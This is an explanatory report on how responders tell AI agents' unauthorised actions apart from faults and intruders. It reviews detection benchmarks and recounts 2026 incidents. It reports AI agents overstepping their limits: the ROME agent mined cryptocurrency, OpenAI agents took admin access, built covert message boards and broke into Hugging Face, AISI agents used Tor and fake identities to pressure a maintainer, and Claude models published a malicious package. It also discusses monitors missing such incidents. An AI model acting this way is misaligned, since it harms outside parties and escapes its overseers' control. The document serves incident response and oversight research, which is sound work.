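Companies would like software to do those 10,000 hours of checking, but first someone has to measure how often the software is wrong. Testers need cases whose cause they already know, and the cause of a real incident often stays uncertain. Researchers therefore stage both attacks and look-alikes (harmless activity that leaves the same traces) and count the mistakes.

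### An investigating agent and 794 staged cases

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts in Amazon's cloud. The researchers began with 129 patterns from anonymised incident records. For each pattern they built a small cloud environment, attacked it from a separate account and kept the logs. A language model then produced variations with different names, regions, times and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. The final set had 475 attacks and 319 look-alikes, which included legitimate work by administrators, files made public on purpose, automated software builds and access by partner companies.

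Averaged over ten runs, the agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14. It dismissed 73.4% of the look-alikes and raised false alarms on the other 85. The researchers combine the detection rate $d$ and the share of look-alikes dismissed, $r$, into one score:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,d\,r}{9\,r + d}$$

The formula gives detection nine times the weight, because a missed attack lets the attacker carry on, while a false alarm costs only an analyst's time. The agent scored 0.942. (The paper's printed formula has $d$ and $r$ swapped in the denominator, which would give 0.75, but the reported scores fit the version above.)

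With this weighting, a high score is weak evidence that an agent can recognise look-alikes. An agent that caught every attack and decided each look-alike by coin toss would score 0.91, above the 0.86 the paper reports for human analysts.

Begimher and colleagues took that human score from unspecified operational data, not from people working on these cases. In that data, experienced analysts detect about 85 to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of harmless alerts. Their alerts may have been easier or harder than the agent's. A company's records also include a missed attack only if someone found it later, so the analysts' true detection rate could be lower.

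The labelling of the cases is more direct evidence about people. Five engineers with three to eight years' experience labelled the cases, with one engineer labelling each case and another reviewing it. The two agreed on whether the case was an attack 94.2% of the time, so they disagreed on roughly one case in 17, even though the reviewer started from the first engineer's label.

An agent can also reach the right verdict by repeating what is already in the alert, so the researchers measured how much of the evidence on the engineers' list the agent found for itself.

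| Type of case | Attacks detected | Look-alikes dismissed | Expected new evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious program | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |

The agent did worst with malicious programs, where it mistook more than half of the look-alikes for attacks. Its logs covered requests to the cloud service, but not which programs ran inside a machine or which files they opened. A responder who had only network records for a sandbox would lack the same information. The rates in the table imply about 100 false alarms instead of 85, so the overall result may slightly overstate the agent's performance.

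### The same agent in a realistic queue

Three in five of these cases were attacks, partly because the researchers turned past false alarms into attacks by adding real attack steps. With that mix, 84% of the alerts the agent confirmed were genuine.

If the agent instead worked through 100,000 alerts, of which one in 1,000 was real, it would confirm 97 of the 100 real alerts and about 26,600 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.4% of the alerts it confirmed would be real. A confirmation from this agent has a likelihood ratio of 3.6, which means it multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 3.6. When those odds start at about one in a thousand, they remain low after a confirmation.

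The agent's dismissals would be much more useful. It would close about 73,300 alerts, of which only three would be real. At the invented company, which gets 1,009 alerts a month, it would leave about 275 for the responders, or nine a day instead of 34, well within the 30 they can examine. It would also wrongly close a genuine alert about once every four months, which might be acceptable for most kinds of alert but not for one about weights being copied out.

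Results are similar for logs in which attacks really are rare. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) used records from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a team attacked machines that were also doing ordinary work. Its detector learns how each named program, file and network port normally behaves, then flags any that behaves differently. In one set of logs, 118 of about 700,000 such items belonged to attacks. The detector flagged 71 of the 118, along with 6,574 harmless items. That was fewer than 1% of the harmless items, but it meant that only about 1% of all flagged items belonged to attacks. Across seven sets of logs, that share ranged from 0.4% to 1.4%.

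Another detector, Orthrus, flagged only eight items in the same logs. All eight were genuine, but it missed the other 110 genuine items. That could still be the better result for a small team if the eight include something from every attack, because an investigator can follow one genuine item to others.

Yan and colleagues then had a group of language models investigate the flagged items. The models could compare each item with harmless ones that had the same name or behaved similarly. When the researchers removed both comparisons, the model judging the alerts tended to treat anything irregular as an attack. Each item it confirmed led to more suspicious items, which it also confirmed, until the system ran out of computing resources. Ordinary logs contain many irregular events, so a responder who has never looked at logs from an uneventful night could easily make the same mistake.

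### Which harmless work fools detectors

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) generated the logs of an imaginary company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The company has 200 staff and 23 services and produces about 415,000 log entries a day. The generator inserts 26 types of attack, along with labelled look-alikes including emergency repairs, routine maintenance, service launches, nightly backups, performance-measuring tools and newly installed software. The labels let researchers trace a false alarm to its cause.

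Simple rules that match known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Canale got much better results by adding up weak signals about the same person, machine or service and giving less weight to rules that fire often. If a rule fires $f$ times a day, a signal of strength $s$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}$$

and raises the running risk from $R$ to $1-(1-R)(1-w)$. A signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if the rule fires 90 times. This method found 62% of the attacks with 30 false alarms a day.

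In a separate run with 36 hours of scored activity, it raised 49 false alarms, 24 of which involved the labelled look-alikes. Canale then had Google's Gemini 4 review every alert and close those it judged harmless. Five false alarms remained, four of which involved look-alikes. The numbers are small but suggest that look-alikes are harder for a language model to clear than other false alarms.

Gemini also closed every alert about 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. The Amazon agent missed few attacks but confirmed many look-alikes as attacks. Canale reduced the number of attacks Gemini missed by using a fixed rule to send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and letting the model close others only when it was at least 90% confident. With these changes and better detectors, the system caught 61% of all attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and Gemini missed none of the 25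 attacks that depended on its verdict. On three newly generated sets of logs, it missed four of 23.

Nightly backups are the most instructive look-alike for anyone guarding model weights. In 14 of the simulated attacks, someone copied unusually large amounts of data from one site to another. No detector with a workable number of false alarms caught any of these attacks. Canale then added a check on the volume of data moved. A version that ignored the time of day caught two of the 14, and all ten of its false alarms came from backups, which run at about 30 times the daytime level. The backups also made normal traffic look so variable that the attackers' copying no longer stood out. A version that compared each transfer with others at the same hour caught seven and raised no false alarms. It was written to fix a gap already found in these logs, so it might do less well elsewhere.

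The detector found 70% of the attacks that used a new malicious program when staff installed no new harmless programs, but 5% when there were 300 new harmless programs a day. New programs had become so common that the detector gave almost no weight to whether a program had been seen before. A sandbox where agents install packages and write scripts all day could have the same effect.

Other look-alikes did less damage. A service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised false alarms from 30 to 35 a day. In a simulation, software that isolated suspects automatically took 16 actions a day, two of them against look-alikes such as an engineer making repairs.

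Some false alarms came from missing background information. False alarms rose by 64% when the detector lacked the list of who owns which device, because it treated a person and their laptop as unrelated. A set of ordinary rules raised nine more false alarms a day without the on-call schedule, because it flagged people who were supposed to be working at night.

### An agent and its harmless twin

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, aimed to find AI agents that employees run on work laptops without approval. They wrote scripts that held a connection to a model provider and sent commands to the laptop, as an agent would. For look-alikes, they made three copies that differed only in connecting to an ordinary service, such as a public index of software packages. The agent scripts used invalid keys, so they had no working model behind them either.

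The argument for why behaviour can't separate them is short. Let $\beta(p)$ be the behaviour of a program $p$, including the other programs it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Let $\iota(p)$ be the identities involved, such as the program's publisher and the name of the remote service. If an agent $a$ and its twin $b$ have the same behaviour, then for any detector $f$ that uses only behaviour,

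$$\beta(a) = \beta(b) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\beta(a)) = f(\beta(b))$$

When an attack and a look-alike give a detector the same input, it must either flag both and raise a false alarm, or flag neither and miss the attack. More training data can't help the detector tell them apart.

Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial and note that it has limited reach, because real agents and real automation are seldom exactly alike. For example, an agent may wait for a model's reply and act as soon as it ends, and a detector could use that timing. They did not test such a detector.

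The researchers also tested two simpler behavioural rules that flag any program that has a secure web connection and has started a command line. Both rules flagged four of the nine harmless programs in the test (all three twins and an ordinary package installation). One rule caught nine of the 12 agents, and the other caught ten. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, caught all 12 in most runs and flagged none of the harmless programs. The detector's results come from one laptop, and the researchers had corrected two faults in it after it failed on the same cases.

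A responder may also arrive too late to find any local record of whose service is at the other end of a live connection. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector relied on Windows's cache of recently used names. In a six-minute test with four such providers, every connection stayed open to the end, but the detector could not identify any of them after about five minutes.

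Some look-alikes occur without anyone designing them. Yan and colleagues traced most of their false alarms to programs that make similar low-level requests, such as the command that moves a file and the command that waits. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their tests, and their detector attributed a program from one of the tests to the agent. This was technically correct, since the agent had set off the chain of events that started the program, but the program was part of the experiment.

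When the files are model weights, even the destination may not distinguish the twins, because an unauthorised agent using a backup job's credentials could send the same files to the same account. Neither $\beta$ nor $\iota$ includes permission.

### How close these tests come to self-exfiltration

None of the four studies includes an AI system copying its own weights. The nearest case is in Canale's generator, where an employee's personal job loads the weights of the company's main model. This is one of ten attack types added after the detection rules were finished. The complete system found 88% of attacks of types known when the rules were written, but only 14 of the 81 attacks (17%) of later types. Self-exfiltration would be new to almost any detector in use, so 17% is probably a better guide than 88% to how often it would be detected, although an unusually large transfer might reveal it.

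The generator also makes attacks far too common, with about 49 a day at a company of 200 people. If the real rate were one a month and nothing else changed, the complete system would find an attack about every seven weeks and raise nearly 300 false alarms in between. The detectors did even worse when Canale ran them on real logs, 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included a staged attack. The detectors found the attackers only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day. Login records alone gave them little to cross-check, so a developer with records from many systems should do better.

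In these studies, most of the look-alikes are permitted work, and the attackers are mostly outsiders or dishonest staff. The responder to the 02:14 alert also has to consider faults, which the studies hardly cover. Canale delayed some log entries and dropped 2% of them, and detection fell only from 62% to 58%. That is reassuring about late logs, but Canale didn't test whether anyone would mistake a retry or a wrong clock for an agent.

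The tests may be too hard in one respect, because the detectors had no transcripts, which a developer investigating its own agent usually has. Anthropic has used transcripts by replaying real agent incidents through monitors, but there are few incidents to replay.

A test closer to incident triage could use matched pairs, in which an approved job and an unapproved agent copy the same dummy weights with the same command. Other cases would contain only a retry, a late log or a clock that runs fast. The testers would mix all of these into thousands of uneventful runs and give the same records to software and to on-call staff. The list of approved transfers would be available to anyone who chose to check it.

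## Real cases of agents crossing boundaries and how responders first read them

The people who handled the real incidents of 2025 and 2026 had to use alerts, logs and transcripts to work out what had happened, without the advance knowledge that someone staging a test has. Several of them started with an explanation that was wrong or incomplete.

Responders made different kinds of mistakes. In a detection error, nobody notices the activity. In an attribution error, somebody notices it but gets the cause wrong, for example by blaming an intruder for something an agent did. In a severity error, responders know the cause but misjudge the danger. A better monitor can reduce detection errors, but it won't help a team that already has the alert, knows the cause and decides to let the run continue.

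### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

The earliest case appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team at Alibaba that was training an agent model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, assuming that either someone had misconfigured the egress controls or an outsider had broken in.

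Both explanations were reasonable, since intruders often use stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and records of training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was running code, and the model's logs contained the tool calls that had led to it. In one case, the agent had opened a remote-access connection from a company machine to an outside address. Agents had also mined cryptocurrency on hardware meant for training. The prompts had not asked for the connection or the mining, and the tasks did not require them.

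The logged tool calls are stronger evidence than the matching times. The team doesn't say how many alerts there were or how many agents were running at once, so an outsider can't work out how many matches to expect by chance.

The first explanation may also have been partly right. The team's sandbox software was supposed to control what each sandbox could reach, but the agent's traffic got out, perhaps because someone had misconfigured the software.

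The team gives no dates for the alerts, so the delay before it found the right explanation is unknown. It doesn't mention any weights leaving, but it also doesn't describe what passed through the remote-access connection, so the omission is weaker evidence that no weights left than an explicit denial would be.

### The right cause and the wrong severity at OpenAI

At OpenAI, responders correctly identified the cause of an alert in June, and two weeks later the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a detailed chronology, from which these are the main signals:

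| Date in 2026 | Signal | First reading | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using a shared message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no security response | Agents had been leaving each other notes for two weeks |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a port sweep | Agents in a cybersecurity test caused it, and the test can continue | Agents had gained administrator rights the evening before |
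| 5 July | A server has failed after heavy use by agents | The server has suffered an administrator-level compromise | Agents were using the server to coordinate |
| 17 July | Hugging Face has announced a break-in | OpenAI's data there may be at risk | OpenAI's own agents did it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity in the identity system | Agents in a cybersecurity test are misbehaving | The Hugging Face break-in was connected |

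The server that failed supplied software packages to the agents' sandboxes. From 12 May, agents in training used it to leave notes for one another, at first to ask for a file that a task required but the sandbox couldn't reach. These notes grew into the message board.

A port sweep checks which services on a network accept connections. On 27 June, responders traced one to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

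OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A port sweep is expected from an agent told to attack a simulated network, so they may have treated the alert as a benign trigger. But the exercise was not supposed to include a message board or a stepping stone. Staff detected the activity and attributed it correctly but misjudged its severity. The agents kept their administrator access for another week and used it to run their own programs on the server.

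Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI's responders investigated and found an unauthorised account, unauthorised programs and changed settings. An outage is usually a fault, and a team that only wanted the service back could have just restarted the server. The responders took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours after they opened the security incident, with the known weakness blocked. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

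Some responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were unaware of it. The takeover therefore looked to them like a weakness in one piece of software, which engineers could repair. If they had known that agents in separate runs were sharing what they learned, they would have had more reason to expect the agents to find another way out.

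They found one shortly after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. It used a different weakness, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. Some of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model.

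Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might have achieved little by itself, because the same model would have been back after the next restart. It would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find out what its agents were doing.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee is examining OpenAI's response, called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests. The June decision probably looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The July restart is harder to defend, because by then staff knew about the server takeover and had thought it serious enough to revoke the agents' credentials.

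### Two investigations of one break-in

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 took part. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis. The Decoder also reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

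"Outside intruder" was the correct explanation for Hugging Face, although from OpenAI's point of view the same activity was an agent's unauthorised action. A company that has ruled out its own agents may therefore still be dealing with someone else's.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was affected. The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run but saw no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys and had taken control of the machine running the package server. Some of that day's agents had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

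The two investigations came together on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The match wasn't conclusive, because the agents had used some publicly exposed credentials that a second attacker could also have found. But Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Two unrelated attackers are very unlikely to have had all of these in common.

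OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the port-sweep alert. By then the agents had copied private data and source code out of Hugging Face and sent a signing key from OpenAI's package server to an outside site. OpenAI reports no weights leaving. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model's family and believed it had shut down all work with those models. It later identified another version from the family and shut it down on 29 July.

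### OpenAI's claim about its new monitors

OpenAI has since extended the software that reads its models' reasoning and actions to cover training and evaluations. It claims the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The first confirmed disclosure from Hugging Face's systems came early on 11 July, so the page would have arrived by early on 10 July. The agents had been reaching the internet since 8 July.

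The claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident closely and did not give a false-positive rate for the same software on ordinary runs. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the software would distinguish an incident like this from an ordinary cybersecurity evaluation or page staff about both.

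An earlier page would have corrected only the detection error. On 27 June, staff already had an alert and had found the message board, but they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has therefore also changed what it expects of staff after a severe alert, including its 30-minute limit for showing that the alert is false.

### Three days unnoticed at AISI

On the morning of 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The people running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

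AISI doesn't describe any mistaken first explanation. The reviewers had an advantage over Alibaba's because they were running the test themselves and knew what it allowed. They could also read the malicious code, which was on a public website. OpenAI's news may have made them quicker to suspect an agent.

Responders took much longer to notice the activity than to explain it. It began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring detected it only later. AISI eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent created fake identities to pressure a project's maintainer into approving its code, but the maintainer refused. The agent's use of Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub triggered the alert, not its attempts to deceive people. Because the test allowed internet access, an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might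 have gone unnoticed for longer.

The investigation also found that, in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. A responder who found this first could easily have recorded the whole incident as a configuration error. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the incident. In its published account, AISI was still unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

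AISI reports no weights leaving. The models it was testing belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own servers presumably held the weights.

### Anthropic's revised judgement

Anthropic's first signal was OpenAI's disclosure. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. A fourth, from January, was found in August.

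Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Nobody seems to have traced the package to an AI agent until Anthropic read the transcripts.

Anthropic's first explanation rested largely on what the models had written. The prompts had told them that they had no internet access, and their reasoning often described the real systems they found as part of a simulation. The company therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced this with a less favourable reading of all three models:

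| Model | Reading in July | Reading in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew the target was real but assumed it belonged to the exercise | Acted recklessly, because it almost never questioned that assumption |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Believed it was in a simulation | Discounted strong evidence that it was not |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it saw that the target was real | May have stopped by luck |

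Much of the new evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, after editing what it had seen, and watched whether its actions changed. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results one at a time without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but didn't while it had a task to finish.

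The internal model's decision to stop was weak grounds for optimism, because it kept attacking the target in most cases when researchers reran parts of the incident. Opus 4.7 did better in the experiments. It was much less likely to continue when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a clear statement of the permitted targets might have prevented that incident.

Anthropic now thinks that Claude's statements about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident had a similar weakness. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. OpenAI's new monitors also read reasoning, so they might do worse on an incident where the agents' reasoning was less candid.

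The July judgement was right that the misconfiguration was a cause, but it dismissed another cause too early. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the evaluations had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks.

Anthropic stated in July that Claude had not exfiltrated itself in any of the first three incidents, and it reports no weights leaving in the fourth. The models did take other organisations' data, including credentials and user records.

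METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have published its findings. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is separate from this investigation. It is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it can't confirm or correct the company's account of the incidents.

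### Where the time went

The published dates allow a rough comparison of how long each activity went on before staff understood it:

| Case | Activity began | Staff understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| OpenAI, takeover of the package server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
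| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

Staff at AISI and Anthropic found the agent's role within a day of starting to read transcripts for signs of misconduct, and nearly all of the delay came before that. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff had looked at the agents' activity on 27 June and decided to let it continue.

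Companies should probably read more transcripts, but in all these cases the transcript contained the answer. When an agent has done nothing wrong, the transcript contains no sign of misconduct, and the responder still has to find the fault that caused the alert, such as a retry or a wrong clock. That may take much longer than a day. The table also makes typical delays look shorter than they are, because it can't include incidents that nobody has found yet.

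### What published cases leave out

In all of these cases, an agent really had done something it shouldn't have. Companies have reasons to publish such events, especially when someone outside the company was harmed, but they seldom publish false alarms.

Suppose responders at several companies attribute 1,000 alerts to misconfiguration in a year and are right about 990 of them. If the companies publish only the ten mistakes, readers will see only cases in which that explanation was wrong, even though it was right 99% of the time. The ROME case is therefore good evidence that an agent's actions can look like an intruder's, but it doesn't show how often a suspected intruder is really an agent.

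Unnoticed and unpublished incidents are also missing, which makes agents look better behaved than they are. Nobody knows how many incidents or false alarms are missing, so the two gaps may not cancel out.

Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to when agents began to misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents within nine days of each other in July 2026, but Anthropic's had happened over several months. Anthropic found them because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, so the incidents looked more clustered in time than they were.

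In August, METR (2026) published a rare negative result: an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. The same update describes two incidents that METR attributes to outside attackers. In March, attackers stole a key for public AI models and ran up substantial charges. A responder would see something similar if an agent used a valid key to start unauthorised runs, so the theft is a useful example of the outside-intruder explanation being right. METR disclosed it although it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

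Most of these histories also come from the organisations whose decisions they describe. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices and read its transcripts, but their agreement excluded how the company detected and responded to the incident, so the account of who knew what on 27 June and 5 July still depends on what OpenAI has said. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say they knew harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

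Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They argue that this is a reason for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) also told Hawley's subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing.

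An investigator with such powers could establish what happened in the serious cases, but would learn little about ordinary alerts unless someone had kept records of them. Companies could make it possible to compare the two by publishing how many alerts of each type they received, how responders first explained them and how many of those explanations later changed. None of the four organisations seems to have done this.

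## Which evidence separates a fault from an agent's action

Responders at Alibaba changed their explanation when they found the tool calls behind the suspicious traffic. Those at OpenAI did so when Hugging Face recognised credentials that the agents had stored. In both cases, responders identified the cause from a record in a different system from the one that raised the first alert.

Responders have to ask separately whether the event happened, whether the agent caused it, and whether the agent intended it. Suppose an agent sends a file to an approved server, and a gateway sends the file again after the agent has stopped. The second transfer happened, and the agent's request led to it, but the agent did not intend it.

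*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of AI agents, similarly separates what occurred, what caused it and who is accountable for it. Being accountable for an event is different from intending it. For example, a company may be accountable for leaving a firewall open even if its agent misunderstood the rules.

### What each explanation predicts

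A record helps choose between two explanations only if it would probably look different under each. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, teaches investigators to list the plausible explanations, predict what traces each would leave, and search for those traces. Without the predictions, almost any odd record can look like a sign of guilt. In one of Casey's examples, someone stated as a certainty that a user had set a computer's clock back, although Windows can save new content under an old file's date by itself and nothing showed that the user had acted deliberately.

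The table below compares a fault with an unauthorised action by an agent.

| Evidence | Expected from a fault | Expected from an agent's action | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain from tool call to connection | The chain leads back to a timer, a retry or another service | A tool call started the program that opened the connection | A job the agent set up may run hours later under another program's name |
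| Access to weight files | No access, or access by the usual jobs | A program the agent started reads the files | If nobody logs file access, a real copy leaves no trace here |
| Destination and its owner | A service the company already uses | An account nobody at the company can identify | Cloud customers share addresses, and an agent can misuse an approved account |
| New accounts or credentials | None, or routine renewals | Accounts or keys that nobody approved | An agent may need only the credentials it already has |
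| Volume | Often repeated transfers of the same size | For a full copy, roughly the size of the weights | Backups are just as large, and passwords take up almost no space |
| Recurrence after a clean restart without the agent | The alert returns | The alert stops | A rare fault may not return in time, and a job the agent left on another machine may survive |
| Agreement between independently kept logs | Often only one log contains the event | Host, network and destination logs all contain it | Two logs may copy the same faulty source |

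An outside intruder would leave many of the same traces as an agent, but the chain of events would lead back to the intruder's login instead of an agent's tool call. Permitted work can leave nearly all the same evidence as an agent's unauthorised action, so the responder also has to check whether the work was approved.

Access logs for the weight files are the most direct evidence of whether a model exfiltrated itself, because nothing can copy the weights without reading them. If the storage system's log is complete and only the usual jobs opened the files, no one copied them from that store, even if the network traffic looked strange. The responder has to check every place that holds a copy, including the servers that run the model.

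Unapproved accounts are good evidence that someone acted, since a retry or a wrong clock doesn't register a new user. However, an account alone doesn't show who made it. Such accounts appeared in several of the 2026 incidents. An agent in AISI's tests created fake identities, and Claude Mythos 5 registered an account to publish its package.

In the restart test, an engineer runs a clean copy of the sandbox without the agent. The result is less clear if the alert doesn't return, because a connection fault that occurs at random about once a week has an 87% chance of not appearing in a one-day test. Rerunning the agent has the same weakness, because an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of 20 has a 60% chance of not breaking it in ten reruns. Someone also has to copy the records before restarting anything, because resetting an agent's container at OpenAI erased recent activity from its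 transcript.

### From a tool call to a connection

To show that the agent caused a connection, the responder needs a chain of records linking the model's request to the program that opened the connection. Ordinary logs usually cover only part of this chain. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a log of tool calls may contain only a successful request to run a script, while the operating system's log contains only a program writing to a file. Neither log is enough to tell harmless work from an attack.

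AgentSight, a monitoring tool, matches a log of the model's replies to a log of system actions using three clues. It tracks which program started which, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and checks whether a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the action. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send out a file of account details. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37 and connected the page to the transfer. It slowed the agent's work by about 3% on average.

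These clues work best when the effect follows quickly. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent wrote a job for the machine's scheduler, which ran it an hour later and opened a connection. The agent had not started the scheduler, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window. The AgentLoupe tool therefore labels each exchange with the model and passes the label to the programs, files and connections that follow from it. The job's file still carried the label when the scheduler opened it, so the tool could trace the connection back to the original request.

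Labels can also spread too far. If every program that opens a labelled file inherits the label, a shared settings file could make many unrelated programs look like the agent's work. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label with each new prompt and keeping a link to the old one. They haven't measured how often their tool makes a false link or misses a real one. They support their claim that it outperforms AgentSight with an argument and two case studies, not a side-by-side test. The labels also stay within one machine's operating system, so a request that goes through a separate proxy needs another link, such as a request number that both machines log.

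A network address is a poor substitute for such a chain. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, explains that many machines can share one address, so the address may point to the wrong machine even when several independent logs agree on it. In one investigation, officers took a warrant to a suspected hacker's home and found that someone else had broken into the owner's computer.

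A chain shows that the agent's action came before the event and was connected to it. Whether the event would have happened anyway is a further question, and Sardianos and colleagues propose to answer it with reruns. Investigators replay the incident many times, with and without one action or agent $X$, and compare how often the event occurs:

$$v(X) = P(\text{event}) - P(\text{event} \mid X \text{ removed})$$

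If the event occurs in 95 of 100 faithful reruns but only 5 of 100 without a certain tool call, the call's effect is 0.90.

This measure breaks down when several agents would have done the same thing. Suppose two agents want to send out the same file and either will do it if the other doesn't. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, although removing both would prevent the transfer. Sardianos and colleagues therefore compare the effect of the whole group, $v(A)$, with the sum of its members' separate effects:

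$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_{a \in A} v(a)}{v(A)}$$

Here $\rho$ is 1, which means the group caused the event but neither member was essential. The attack on Hugging Face probably came close to this, because about 700 agents took part and most were replaceable.

Reruns need the same model version, the same settings, and a recording of every tool's response. They also need access to the model, which conflicts with locking it down. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model in the July incident, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

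### What the size of a transfer can rule out

The volume test is quick and needs no knowledge of the agent's motives. Sending $V$ bytes over a link that carries $R$ bits a second takes at least

$$t = \frac{8V}{R}$$

seconds. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so at one gigabit a second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A 40-megabyte burst takes a third of a second and contains 0.004% of the weights. A full copy would need 25,000 such bursts. Even if someone had stored the same model in a quarter of the space, the burst would contain only 0.016% of it.

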